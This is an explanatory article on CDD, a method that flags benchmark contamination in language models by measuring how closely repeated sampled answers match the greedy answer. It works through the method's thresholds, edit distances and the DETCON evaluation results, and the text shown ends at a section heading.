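# CDD: detecting benchmark contamination from how much a model's repeated answers vary

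## Benchmark contamination and how testers look for it

CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) is a method for detecting whether a language model's training data included the questions used to test it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Generalization or Memorization* (2024). A tester asks the model the same question many times and treats near-identical answers as a sign that the model trained on that question. The method needs only the model's answers, so testers can use it on commercial models whose makers publish neither the training data nor the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

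A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval contains 164 short Python programming problems. A model's score is usually the share it gets right, and readers take that score as a measure of how well the model handles new problems. The score is a less reliable measure of this if the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that a benchmark question, or a reworded version of it, is in the model's training data.

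### How test questions reach a model

Test questions can enter a language model's training data during pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it copied from the web, and typically trains on each document only once. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often in several passes, to adapt it to a task or a style of answering.

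Benchmarks can enter training data through the web, where people publish, quote, discuss and solve them. The 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, so the correct repairs were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have hinted at them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

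Fine-tuning sets can also contain test questions, even when their makers filter them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. One set from a late training stage contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

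Developers now train on large amounts of text written by other models, and some of it restates benchmark items in altered form. Dong and colleagues therefore distinguish explicit contamination, which is training on the test item in its original form, from implicit contamination, which is training on a variant such as a translation, a version with added explanation or a different solution. A GSM8K problem copied into a fine-tuning set with its published solution is an explicit case. An implicit case involves a problem from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, but Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's training data that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share very little wording, yet a model that learns the second has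 learned a way to solve the MBPP problem.

By this standard, every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate in the Olmo 3 data, as did about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The standard is loose, since it also counts training items that pose a more general problem than the test item. Flattening a list is a routine programming exercise, and it is doubtful that every such match should count as contamination.

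*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts rewordings as direct contamination because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented them. It also describes routes to contamination that privacy does not block. A model may have trained on the documents the question writers used, on later news that reveals the answer to a forecasting question, or on so many problems of the same pattern that a new one no longer tests it. A model with web access may also look up the answer during the test. These routes fall outside the definition above, and CDD is not meant to detect them.

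### What exposure does to a score

A model trained on a benchmark's answers may score as well as one that can work them out, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Dong and colleagues illustrated the problem by training CodeLlama, a code-writing model, on a mix of the HumanEval benchmark and other code. As training continued, its HumanEval score kept rising, while its score on MBPP, a benchmark left out of the mix, stalled and even declined.

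*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect under tighter control. Singh wrote 2,048 small database and Python tasks with four possible answers each, and made the right answer depend on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task could be compared between a model that had seen its fact and one that had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded. The design isolates the effect of exposure well, but the figures do not carry over to an ordinary benchmark, where a model might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

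Gains can also spread to questions that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate a benchmark item in substance. When they fine-tuned models on data that included, at that rate, reworded items from the reasoning benchmark MuSR, scores on the MuSR questions left out of training rose by 10 to 11 points. But a question can also be in the training data without changing the model's answer to it. A tester who proves contamination therefore does not know how many points to subtract from the model's score.

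### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and what it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The software that runs the model then has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same question yields the same text every time. This text is called the greedy answer. Temperature sampling instead draws each token at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called the temperature, T. The adjustment sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, these stay the same at temperature 1 and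 become roughly 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07 at temperature 0.8, the usual setting for CDD. As the temperature approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0". An answer drawn at a temperature above 0 is called a temperature sample. Two samples for the same question normally differ, because one different token early on changes the probabilities of everything after it.

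### Contamination without memorisation

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training text word for word or nearly so. Contamination can occur without memorisation, and much of the dispute about CDD concerns the difference between the two. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) gives an example using a GSM8K problem in which Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more. Sela put ten copies of the problem and its solution into the training data of a small model. When training could adjust only a small set of added parameters, the model learned the layout of the worked solutions but wrote a different one each time, so it was contaminated without having memorised the solution. When training could adjust every parameter, the model memorised the solution and kept producing the same text.

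The restricted training in that example was LoRA, a widely used way to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices beside them. If W₀ is a frozen d × k weight matrix, the adapted model uses W₀ + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank, r, determines how many parameters can change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 8 gives 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. In Sela's models, which adapt only some of their matrices, rank 8 left 0.1 to 0.2% of all parameters trainable and rank 256 left 4 to 6%. The rank matters for judging CDD because Dong and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat pretraining and created their contaminated models with LoRA instead.

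Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use the word memorisation more broadly, for any case where a model assigns a training text unusually high probability, and reserve "extraction" for getting the text out. Under either usage, they conclude, failing to extract a text is no evidence that the training data lacked it. Successful extraction can also mislead, at least with short passages. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly for ten tokens. It did so for passages outside its training data about 24% as often as for passages inside it, because some wording is easy to guess.

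### What the tester can see

Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) count more than 50 detection techniques in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, which covers work up to early 2025. The most practical way to sort them is by what the tester needs access to.

A tester who has the training corpus can search it for the benchmark. The standard method is n-gram overlap, which looks for runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters that occur in both. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used 8 tokens for Llama 3. The search takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it misses reworded questions, just as it would miss the match between the two list-flattening programs. Most outsiders also can't run it, because they don't have the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*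 (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in October 2024 none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard had disclosed its training data.

Other detectors need the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a given text. Perplexity measures how predictable the whole text is to the model, with lower values for more predictable text. For a text of N tokens, it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. However, plain, formulaic prose has low perplexity whether or not the model trained on it.

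Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced Min-k% Prob in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The method averages the log probabilities of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, with k normally at 20. It assumes that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model gives low probabilities, and that training on the text raises them. For example, two texts of ten tokens can have the same perplexity but different scores. If eight tokens in the first text have probability 0.6 and two have 0.3, while eight in the second have 0.8 and two have 0.095, both texts have a perplexity of about 1.91. Their Min-20% scores are −1.20 and −2.35, so the method rates the first as more likely to be training text. The method is weaker on common words, which get high probabilities in any text. Later training can also weaken the signal. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey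 of theory about language models, notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback erases the usual traces in the probabilities.

Shi and colleagues describe their access as "black-box", although it includes token probabilities. Ravaut and colleagues call that gray-box access and keep "black-box" for a tester who receives only text, which is clearer. The distinction matters in practice because companies serve the leading models through interfaces that expose few token probabilities or none (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Tells*). A tester can still ask such a model to complete a benchmark question from its first half, ask it to fill in a hidden option of a multiple-choice question, or compare its scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff.

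CDD is one of these text-only methods, because its calculation uses only sampled answers. The survey by Ravaut and colleagues lists it as gray-box in a table but describes it as black-box in the text. Unlike the other methods, CDD compares the model's answers with one another and never with the benchmark's solution. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and placed only CDD under "generation variation".

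### How to grade a detector

Most detectors give each question a score and flag the questions that score above a threshold. Researchers test a detector on questions they already know to be contaminated or clean. Suppose four contaminated questions score 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.05, and four clean ones score 0.50, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.00. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector flags three of the contaminated questions and one clean one. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here six out of eight, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of clean questions wrongly flagged, here one in four, or 25%. The true positive rate is the share of contaminated questions correctly flagged, here three in four, or 75%.

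AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated question scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The example has 16 such pairs. The four contaminated questions score above 4, 4, 3 and 2 clean questions respectively, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

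Accuracy depends heavily on how many questions are contaminated. If 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions had leaked, the same detector would flag 30 leaked questions and 240 clean ones, so only one flag in nine would be right. A detector that never flagged anything would be 96% accurate. Researchers therefore often also report the true positive rate at a threshold that holds the false positive rate to 5%.

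The choice of clean questions can also make a detector look better than it is. Many test sets use old texts as the contaminated group and texts from after the model's training cutoff as the clean one. Ravaut and colleagues recount an experiment in which a simple classifier reached a high AUC on such sets by looking only at which words occur, without using a language model. When Fu and colleagues drew both groups from the same source, the AUC of probability-based detectors fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, on pretraining data. A high AUC is good evidence of a working detector only if the clean items closely resemble the contaminated ones in topic, date and style.

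## How CDD turns repeated answers into a verdict

CDD gives each benchmark question a score between 0 and 1, called peakedness, and compares it with a threshold. To get the score, a tester collects one greedy answer and 50 temperature samples, then counts the token edits that separate each sample from the greedy answer. Peakedness is the share of samples that are only a few edits away. With the default settings, one such sample out of 50 is enough for a verdict of contamination.

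### Collecting answers and counting edits

The tester gives the model the question without its solution. One run at temperature 0 produces the greedy answer, s₀, and 50 runs at temperature 0.8 produce the samples s₁ to s₅₀. If the model has memorised a solution, the greedy answer should be that solution. The samples show whether the model departs from it under random sampling.

The edit distance between two answers a and b, written ED(a, b), usually counts changes to single characters. Dong and colleagues count changes to tokens instead, because a model writes in tokens. Their definition works through the two answers from the front:

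- If both answers start with the same token, drop it from both at no cost.
- If they start with different tokens, drop the first token of a, of b or of both. Each choice costs one edit, and the distance is 1 plus the smallest distance that then remains.
- If one answer has run out, every token left in the other costs one edit.

For example, the code fragments `(x)` and `([x])` differ only in the square brackets. If each symbol is one token, the opening round brackets match, which leaves `x )` and `[ x ] )`. Dropping the x from the first fragment leaves three more edits, dropping the first token from both leaves two, and dropping the opening square bracket from the second leaves one. The last option needs the fewest edits, so the distance is 2, one edit for each square bracket. A computer avoids following every branch by filling in a table of distances between all the shortened versions of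 the two answers. For two answers of 100 tokens, the table has about 10,000 entries.

Dong and colleagues print ten answers from a CodeLlama model that had trained twice on one HumanEval problem. The problem asks for a function that looks at the first k numbers in a list and adds up those with at most two digits. Suppose the greedy answer is the first one printed, `return sum(x for x in arr[:k] if len(str(x)) <= 2)`. It has 23 tokens if every word, number, bracket and operator counts as one, although a real tokenizer may split it a little differently. The other nine answers are then at these distances:

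| Difference from the greedy answer | Number of answers | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Square brackets added around the expression | 2 | 2 |
| Variable x renamed to a or e | 2 | 3 |
| Variable renamed and square brackets added | 1 | 5 |
| Comment about running time added at the start | 1 | 8 |
| Check on the number of digits missing | 1 | 14 |
| Expression reordered, with 0 for longer numbers | 1 | 15 |

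Edit distance measures only wording. Renaming the variable takes three edits and doesn't change what the program does, while changing `<=` to `<` would take one edit and make the program wrong.

### Which answer to compare the samples with

The distances form a distribution, and Dong and colleagues define it in three ways. The most general version compares every sample with every other sample:

ρ(d) = Σ I(ED(sᵢ, sⱼ) = d) / (n(n − 1)/2), with the sum over all pairs i < j

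Here n is the number of samples, and I(·) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So ρ(d) is the share of pairs that are exactly d edits apart. With 50 samples there are 1,225 pairs.

A tester who has the benchmark's own solution, y, can compare each sample with that instead:

ρ′(d) = Σ I(ED(sᵢ, y) = d) / n, with the sum over all n samples

This version measures directly whether the model reproduces the published solution, but it misses implicit contamination. Dong and colleagues also trained CodeLlama on a different solution to the same HumanEval problem, a loop that adds up the numbers one at a time. Five of the ten answers they print from this model copy the loop exactly. With line breaks counted as tokens, the loop is 14 tokens longer than the benchmark's one-line solution, so each copy is at least 14 edits away from it. Comparing the answers with y would therefore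 miss all five copies.

Dong and colleagues therefore replace y with the greedy answer:

ρ₀(d) = Σ I(ED(sᵢ, s₀) = d) / n, with the sum over all n samples

They had observed that a model copies more of its training text the more often it trains on it. The greedy answer can therefore stand in for the solution the model learned, even if the tester has never seen that solution. If the greedy answer in the loop example is also the loop, copies of the loop are now at distance 0 from it. Using the greedy answer also lets CDD work on questions whose answers are private. The drawback is that ρ₀ measures only repetition, so a high value doesn't show where the repeated answer came from.

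Using the greedy answer also cuts the work from 1,225 comparisons to 50, but it can miss repetition that the pairwise version would find, because the greedy answer isn't always the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with `sum` with probability 0.6 and then continues differently each time, and starts with `return` with probability 0.4 and then always writes the same memorised line. The greedy answer starts with `sum`. At temperature 0.8, about 38% of the samples, or 19 of 50, will be the memorised line, but none of them is close to the greedy answer, so the peakedness is about 0. In the pairwise version, those 19 samples would form 171 identical pairs, or 14% of the total.

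### From distances to peakedness

Peakedness adds up the part of the distribution that lies within a small distance of the greedy answer:

Peak = ρ₀(0) + ρ₀(1) + … + ρ₀(αl)

The length l is the number of tokens in the longest sample, capped at 100. A sample counts as close to the greedy answer if it is at most α × l edits away. The similarity limit α is 0.05 by default, which allows five edits when l is 100. CDD's verdict is "contaminated" if the peakedness exceeds the decision threshold ξ, which is 0.01 by default. Dong and colleagues set α and ξ by intuition and found afterwards that other values could improve their results.

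Suppose the longest of 50 samples is 100 tokens. Seven samples are identical to the greedy answer, three are two edits away, two are five edits away and the other 38 are further away. Then ρ₀(0) is 7/50 = 0.14, ρ₀(2) is 0.06 and ρ₀(5) is 0.04. The 12 samples within five edits give a peakedness of 12/50 = 0.24, well above the threshold of 0.01, so the verdict is "contaminated".

The limit of five edits applies only when at least one sample is 100 tokens long. In the HumanEval example, the longest of the ten printed answers has 31 tokens, and 5% of 31 is 1.55, so a sample could differ by only one edit. Only one of the nine answers in the table would then count as close. But l depends on the longest sample, so if one of the 50 samples reached 100 tokens, the limit would rise to five edits for all of them, and six of the same nine answers would count as close. For questions with short answers,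 one long sample can therefore determine how strict the comparison is.

### One match in fifty

With 50 samples, peakedness can only be a multiple of 1/50, or 0.02. A single close sample gives 0.02, which exceeds the default threshold of 0.01. By default, CDD therefore flags a question if at least one of its 50 samples is close to the greedy answer. Any threshold from 0 up to just below 0.02 gives the same verdicts.

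The chance that at least one sample is close rises quickly with the number of samples. Suppose each sample is close with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that none of 50 samples is close is (1 − q)⁵⁰, so the chance of a flag is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. The table gives the chance of a flag for several values of q with 10, 50 and 100 samples at the same threshold.

| Chance that one sample is close (q) | Expected close samples in 50 | Chance of a flag, 50 samples | Chance of a flag, 10 samples | Chance of a flag, 100 samples |
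|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 22.2% | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39.5% | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 2% | 1 | 63.6% | 18.3% | 59.7% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92.3% | 40.1% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% | 65.1% | 99.97% |

The values in the column for 100 samples start out lower than those for 50. One match in 100 gives a peakedness of exactly 0.01, but the rule requires more than 0.01, so the tester needs two matches. Doubling the number of samples without changing ξ therefore makes the rule stricter for questions with rare matches.

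If a model trained on none of HumanEval's 164 problems had q = 0.5% on each, the default rule would wrongly flag about 36 of them. That rate is plausible, since Dong and colleagues report that 0.35% of comparisons were exact matches for CodeLlama on HumanEval before they contaminated the model. They also report that one exposure to the leaked problems made exact matches more than 20 times as common. If every problem had the same rate, each problem's chance of being flagged would be about 16% before the exposure and 97% after it. These figures are rough, because clean matches probably cluster on a few easy problems, which would lower the number of false flags, while samples that differ by one to five edits would raise it. Still, they show that the low threshold catches weak signs of contamination but relies on Dong and colleagues' assumption that clean models almost never produce a close match.

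A rule that needs only one match also can't distinguish a question with one close sample from a question with 50. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) ran CDD with the default α on two benchmarks for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe electronic circuits. The rule flagged every problem in both benchmarks for GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5 it flagged every problem in one and 98.7% in the other, compared with 4% and 6.4% for the much older GPT-2. Wang and colleagues take the high figures as a sign of contamination. But the rule would flag 100% of problems whether each had only one close sample or the model's outputs had collapsed completely.

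The peakedness values keep this information. In an extended version of their paper, Dong and colleagues average the peakedness over all the questions in a benchmark, which needs no threshold, and call the result the Memorization Generalization Index. But different sets of scores can have the same average. It is 0.1 if a tenth of the questions have a peakedness of 1 and the rest have 0, and also if every question has five close samples out of 50. The default rule would flag a tenth of the benchmark in the first case and all of it in the second. Reporting the full list of scores avoids both problems.

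Raising ξ makes CDD require more close samples before it flags a question. At ξ = 0.1, for instance, it needs at least six out of 50, and Dong and colleagues used stricter settings when they tested ChatGPT. Sela chose ξ separately for each experiment on small models because, Sela argued, their peakedness is lower even when they have memorised the data. Sela used the value with the largest Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and deliberately favoured CDD by choosing it on the same questions used to measure accuracy. But with 50 samples, the default already flags a question with a single match, so lowering ξ cannot make CDD more sensitive except by flagging every question regardless of its score. Any other change to the verdicts has to come from requiring more matches.

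### How temperature and the similarity limit change the score

Samples are more likely to differ from the greedy answer at higher temperatures. Suppose the greedy answer has 20 tokens, and at each step the model gives the greedy token a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1. At temperature 1, a sample repeats the whole greedy answer with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At temperature 0.8, the greedy token's probability rises to about 0.94, and the chance of a full repeat rises to 29%. That chance is 92% at temperature 0.4 and 5% at temperature 1.2.

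The model is the same in all four cases, so a peakedness score means little without the temperature that produced it. Near temperature 0, every question gets a score of 1, contaminated or not. At a very high temperature, even memorised answers can vary. The setting of 0.8 is a compromise, random enough to vary an ordinary answer but not a strongly memorised one.

Other sampling rules also affect the score. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and top-p sampling at 0.95. At each step, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. This removes unlikely tokens that might have made an answer differ from the others, so it tends to raise peakedness.

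The similarity limit α sets how much rewording still counts as repetition. At α = 0, only exact copies of the greedy answer count as close. At the default of 0.05, a 100-token answer can have a renamed variable or a few changed words and still count. At larger values, answers that only share a format begin to count too, such as two programs with the same function header and kind of loop.

Wang and colleagues found that the share of flagged problems rose steadily with α and passed 90% on both benchmarks once α was above 0.9. A higher α is a looser criterion because it lets more samples count as close, although they describe it as stricter. The edit distance between two answers can't exceed the length of the longer one. If the tester shortens all answers to the same maximum length and includes the greedy answer when calculating l, then at α = 1 every sample counts as close and every question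 is flagged. High rates when α is near 1 therefore follow from the arithmetic and are not evidence of contamination.

Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, tried α values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but not the default of 0.05. Mathis chose both α and the decision threshold by cross-validation, repeatedly selecting the settings on most of the labelled questions and checking them on the rest. This is sounder than choosing a threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy, but it requires questions that the tester already knows to be contaminated or clean. An auditor of a commercial model usually has no such questions for that model and has to take settings from elsewhere.

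### Answer length and truncation

Longer answers give a sample more chances to diverge. In the example with a 0.94 probability at each step, a sample repeats a 20-token greedy answer 29% of the time but a 100-token one only 0.2% of the time. The allowance of α × l edits offsets some of this difference, but often not much, because two answers that diverge early may have little in common by the end.

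Dong and colleagues cap l at 100 for long answers. A tester can apply the cap in two ways, which can give different results when answers are longer than 100 tokens. One is to compare the complete answers and cap only the number used to calculate the edit limit. The other is to cut every answer to its first 100 tokens before comparing them, as Sela does.

Suppose two answers of 300 tokens share their first 100 tokens and differ almost completely after that. If the tester cuts both to 100 tokens before comparing them, their distance is 0 and the sample counts as close. Compared in full, they may be nearly 200 edits apart, against a limit of five. The paper by Dong and colleagues gives the cap as a setting for l and doesn't describe cutting the answers themselves. Anyone reproducing its figures should check which method the public code uses, in the CDD-TED4LLMs repository, before comparing results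 on long answers.

The 100-token cap probably matters little for the benchmarks in the original tests. Sela gives average solution lengths of 69 tokens for HumanEval and 98 for GSM8K, so most solutions fit within the cap or run only a little past it. The average for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, is 193 tokens, so the cap keeps only about half of a typical solution and the score depends on how the model opens its answer. If a model always starts by restating the question, the restatement takes up part of the 100 tokens and makes the samples look more alike than their reasoning is.

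The number of edits a given α allows also depends on the maximum answer length. Mathis limits answers to 200 tokens to save computing. At that length, an α of 0.1 allows 20 edits, four times as many as the default settings allow, so peakedness scores from the two set-ups are not comparable.

Mathis also tried a version that fixes the length in advance. The tester takes a problem together with its solution and picks three points in the text, near the start, middle and end. At each point, the model receives all the text up to there and generates one greedy continuation and 50 samples, each of at most 10, 20 or 30 tokens. The tester then averages the peakedness at the three points. With 30-token continuations and α at 0.1, a sample counts toward the peakedness if it differs from the greedy continuation by at most three edits. This version can detect a solution that a model has memorized only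 in part, but it requires the solution's text, which the original method does not.

Edit limits also depend on how the tester splits text into tokens. Sela uses the tested model's own tokenizer. If one tokenizer treats a variable name as one token and another splits it into two, changing that name in three places can count as three edits under the first and six under the second. With a limit of five, the sample is then close only under the first tokenizer. When a company does not publish its model's tokenizer, the tester has to use a substitute and should state which one.

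### What the sampling costs

CDD needs 51 answers for each question, while an ordinary benchmark run can use just one. HumanEval's 164 problems therefore require 8,364 answers, or up to about 836,000 tokens if each answer is capped at 100 tokens. Calculating the edit distances adds very little to the computation, since 50 comparisons of 100-token answers take about half a million simple table entries per question.

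Dong and colleagues list the repeated sampling as a limitation and suggest generating the samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Cutting answers at 100 tokens reduces that number, especially on tasks with long solutions, because the tester can stop the model there instead of generating complete answers.

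## The original tests on deliberately contaminated models

Dong and colleagues tested CDD on questions they knew to be contaminated or clean. To build this test set, called DETCON, they trained four open models on benchmark questions and sampled the models' answers. CDD outscored every other detector they tried on it. But its published scores imply that, at the default settings, it flagged about 22% of the clean programming questions and 55% of the clean arithmetic questions. The clean answers came from models without added fine-tuning, so the test may partly measure whether CDD can recognise a fine-tuned model.

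### Building DETCON

DETCON covers programming and what Dong and colleagues call logical reasoning. For programming, they leaked HumanEval to CodeLlama-7B and CodeGen-6.7B, two models that specialise in code. For reasoning, they leaked GSM8K to Llama2-7B and Bloom-7B, two general-purpose models. All four have about seven billion parameters, and all the training used LoRA. The training varied in four ways:

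- They used the leaked items alone or mixed them with other text at ratios of 1:100, 1:1,000 and 1:10,000. The other text came from the training data of StarCoder, an open code model, or from RedPajama, an open corpus modelled on Llama's training data.
- They used three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The paper lists them as 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.00000004.
- They trained for up to 20 passes, so a model had between 1 and 20 exposures to each leaked item.
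- They leaked either the original items or variants. For a variant, they reworded the question and supplied a different correct solution. ChatGPT wrote most of these solutions, and people working with ChatGPT wrote about 10%.

For each question, they picked one of the resulting models at random and recorded its greedy answer and 50 temperature samples as a contaminated item. For the clean items, they recorded a greedy answer and 50 temperature samples per item from the four original models. DETCON has 1,112 items of each kind, and a detector has to label each one as contaminated or clean.

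Both groups use the same benchmarks, so a detector can't succeed on DETCON by picking out clean questions that are newer or worded differently. Many other tests allowed this, which inflated their results. But DETCON's contamination is heavier than in pretraining, where a single exposure is typical. If every number of exposures was equally likely, the average contaminated item had 10.5 exposures, and only one in 20 had just one.

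### Scores for CDD and its competitors

Dong and colleagues compared CDD with five other methods. Perplexity and Min-k% Prob used the probabilities the model gave to the published solution. N-gram overlap looked for shared runs of 13 characters or 13 tokens. Embedding similarity turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close two lists are. The LLM Decontaminator, described in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), uses embeddings to find the training items most similar to a test question, then asks a strong language model whether any is a reworded copy.

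N-gram overlap and the LLM Decontaminator are tools for searching training data. DETCON doesn't supply training data, so Dong and colleagues presumably used the tools to compare the model's answers with the published solution. The tools' low scores are therefore poor evidence of how well they work on a training corpus.

The table gives the results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the true positive rate.

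| Detector | Code: accuracy | Code: F1 | Code: AUC | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: F1 | Reasoning: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram, characters | 0.484 | 0.593 | – | 0.564 | 0.670 | – |
| N-gram, tokens | 0.541 | 0.302 | – | 0.656 | 0.498 | – |
| Embedding similarity | 0.524 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.592 | 0.645 | 0.668 |
| Perplexity | 0.513 | 0.593 | 0.491 | 0.497 | 0.664 | 0.699 |
| Min-k% Prob | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.565 | 0.527 | 0.677 | 0.698 |
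| LLM Decontaminator | 0.535 | 0.578 | – | 0.509 | 0.433 | – |
| CDD | 0.715 | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.706 | 0.765 | 0.846 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "21.8%-30.2%" for CDD. These are relative gains in the average of the three metrics. On code, CDD averaged 0.724 and the best competitor, the LLM Decontaminator, averaged 0.556, a gain of 30.2%. On reasoning, CDD averaged 0.773 and embedding similarity 0.635, a gain of 21.8%. In accuracy alone, CDD beat the best competitor by 15 percentage points on code and 5 on reasoning.

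The averages also make weak detectors look better than they are. With equal numbers of contaminated and clean items, a detector that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 0.5, an F1 of 0.667 and an AUC of 0.5, which average 0.556. CDD's 30.2% gain on code was over competitors whose averages were no higher than that.

### The error rates behind the scores

Accuracy and F1 together determine how often a detector flags contaminated items and how often it flags clean ones. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, and suppose that half the items in each domain are contaminated. Accuracy, A, and F1, F, are then:

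A = (t + 1 − f)/2

F = 2t/(1 + t + f)

The equation for accuracy gives f = t + 1 − 2A. Substituting this into the equation for F1 gives F = t/(1 + t − A), and solving for t gives:

t = F(1 − A)/(1 − F)

If the tests had equal numbers of contaminated and clean cases, CDD's accuracy and F1 scores imply how often it flagged each kind. On code, where accuracy was 0.715 and F1 was 0.694, it flagged about 64.6% of contaminated cases (0.694 × 0.285/0.306) and 21.6% of clean ones (0.646 + 1 − 1.430). On reasoning, where accuracy was 0.706 and F1 was 0.765, it flagged about 95.7% of contaminated cases (0.765 × 0.294/0.235) and 54.5% of clean ones (0.957 + 1 − 1.412).

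Dong and colleagues state that DETCON has equal numbers of contaminated and clean items overall, but not that each domain does. The perplexity scores on reasoning suggest that the domains are evenly split too. A detector that flags everything has an accuracy equal to the contaminated share, p, and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). If p is 0.497, F1 is 0.664, and these match perplexity's two scores in the table. If reasoning is evenly split, code must be too, because the totals are equal. The result doesn't depend on a perfect split. If 55% of the reasoning items were contaminated, CDD would have flagged 87% of them and 49% of the clean ones.

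The same algebra gives rates for every detector:

| Detector | Code: contaminated items flagged | Code: clean items flagged | Reasoning: contaminated items flagged | Reasoning: clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram, characters | 75% | 78% | 89% | 76% |
| N-gram, tokens | 20% | 12% | 34% | 3% |
| Embedding similarity | 63% | 58% | 74% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| Min-k% Prob | 48% | 36% | 99% | 94% |
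| LLM Decontaminator | 64% | 57% | 37% | 36% |
| CDD | 65% | 22% | 96% | 55% |

On code, CDD caught about as many contaminated items as embedding similarity or the LLM Decontaminator and raised less than half as many false alarms. On reasoning, its false alarm rate of 55% was about the same as that of embedding similarity, but it caught 96% of the contaminated items instead of 74%. That false alarm rate is too high to judge a single question by. If 100 questions in a 1,000-question arithmetic benchmark had leaked, CDD would flag about 96 of them along with 491 clean ones, so only one flag in six would be correct. At the rates measured on code, one flag in four would be correct.

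Part of the problem is the default threshold, which a single close sample is enough to pass. If each sample had a 1.6% chance of being close, CDD would flag a clean question 55% of the time. Contaminated reasoning items usually had higher peakedness than clean ones (AUC 0.846). A stricter threshold would remove some false alarms but miss more leaks.

The derived rates also suggest that the smallest learning rate in the paper is a misprint. Training at 0.00000004 would hardly change a model, so CDD would flag its answers about as often as clean ones. If a third of the contaminated reasoning items came from such models, CDD could have flagged at most 85% of the contaminated items, well short of 96%. In one plot in the extended version of the paper, Dong and colleagues label the same setting 0.00004, which fits the results better.

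### The effect of one exposure

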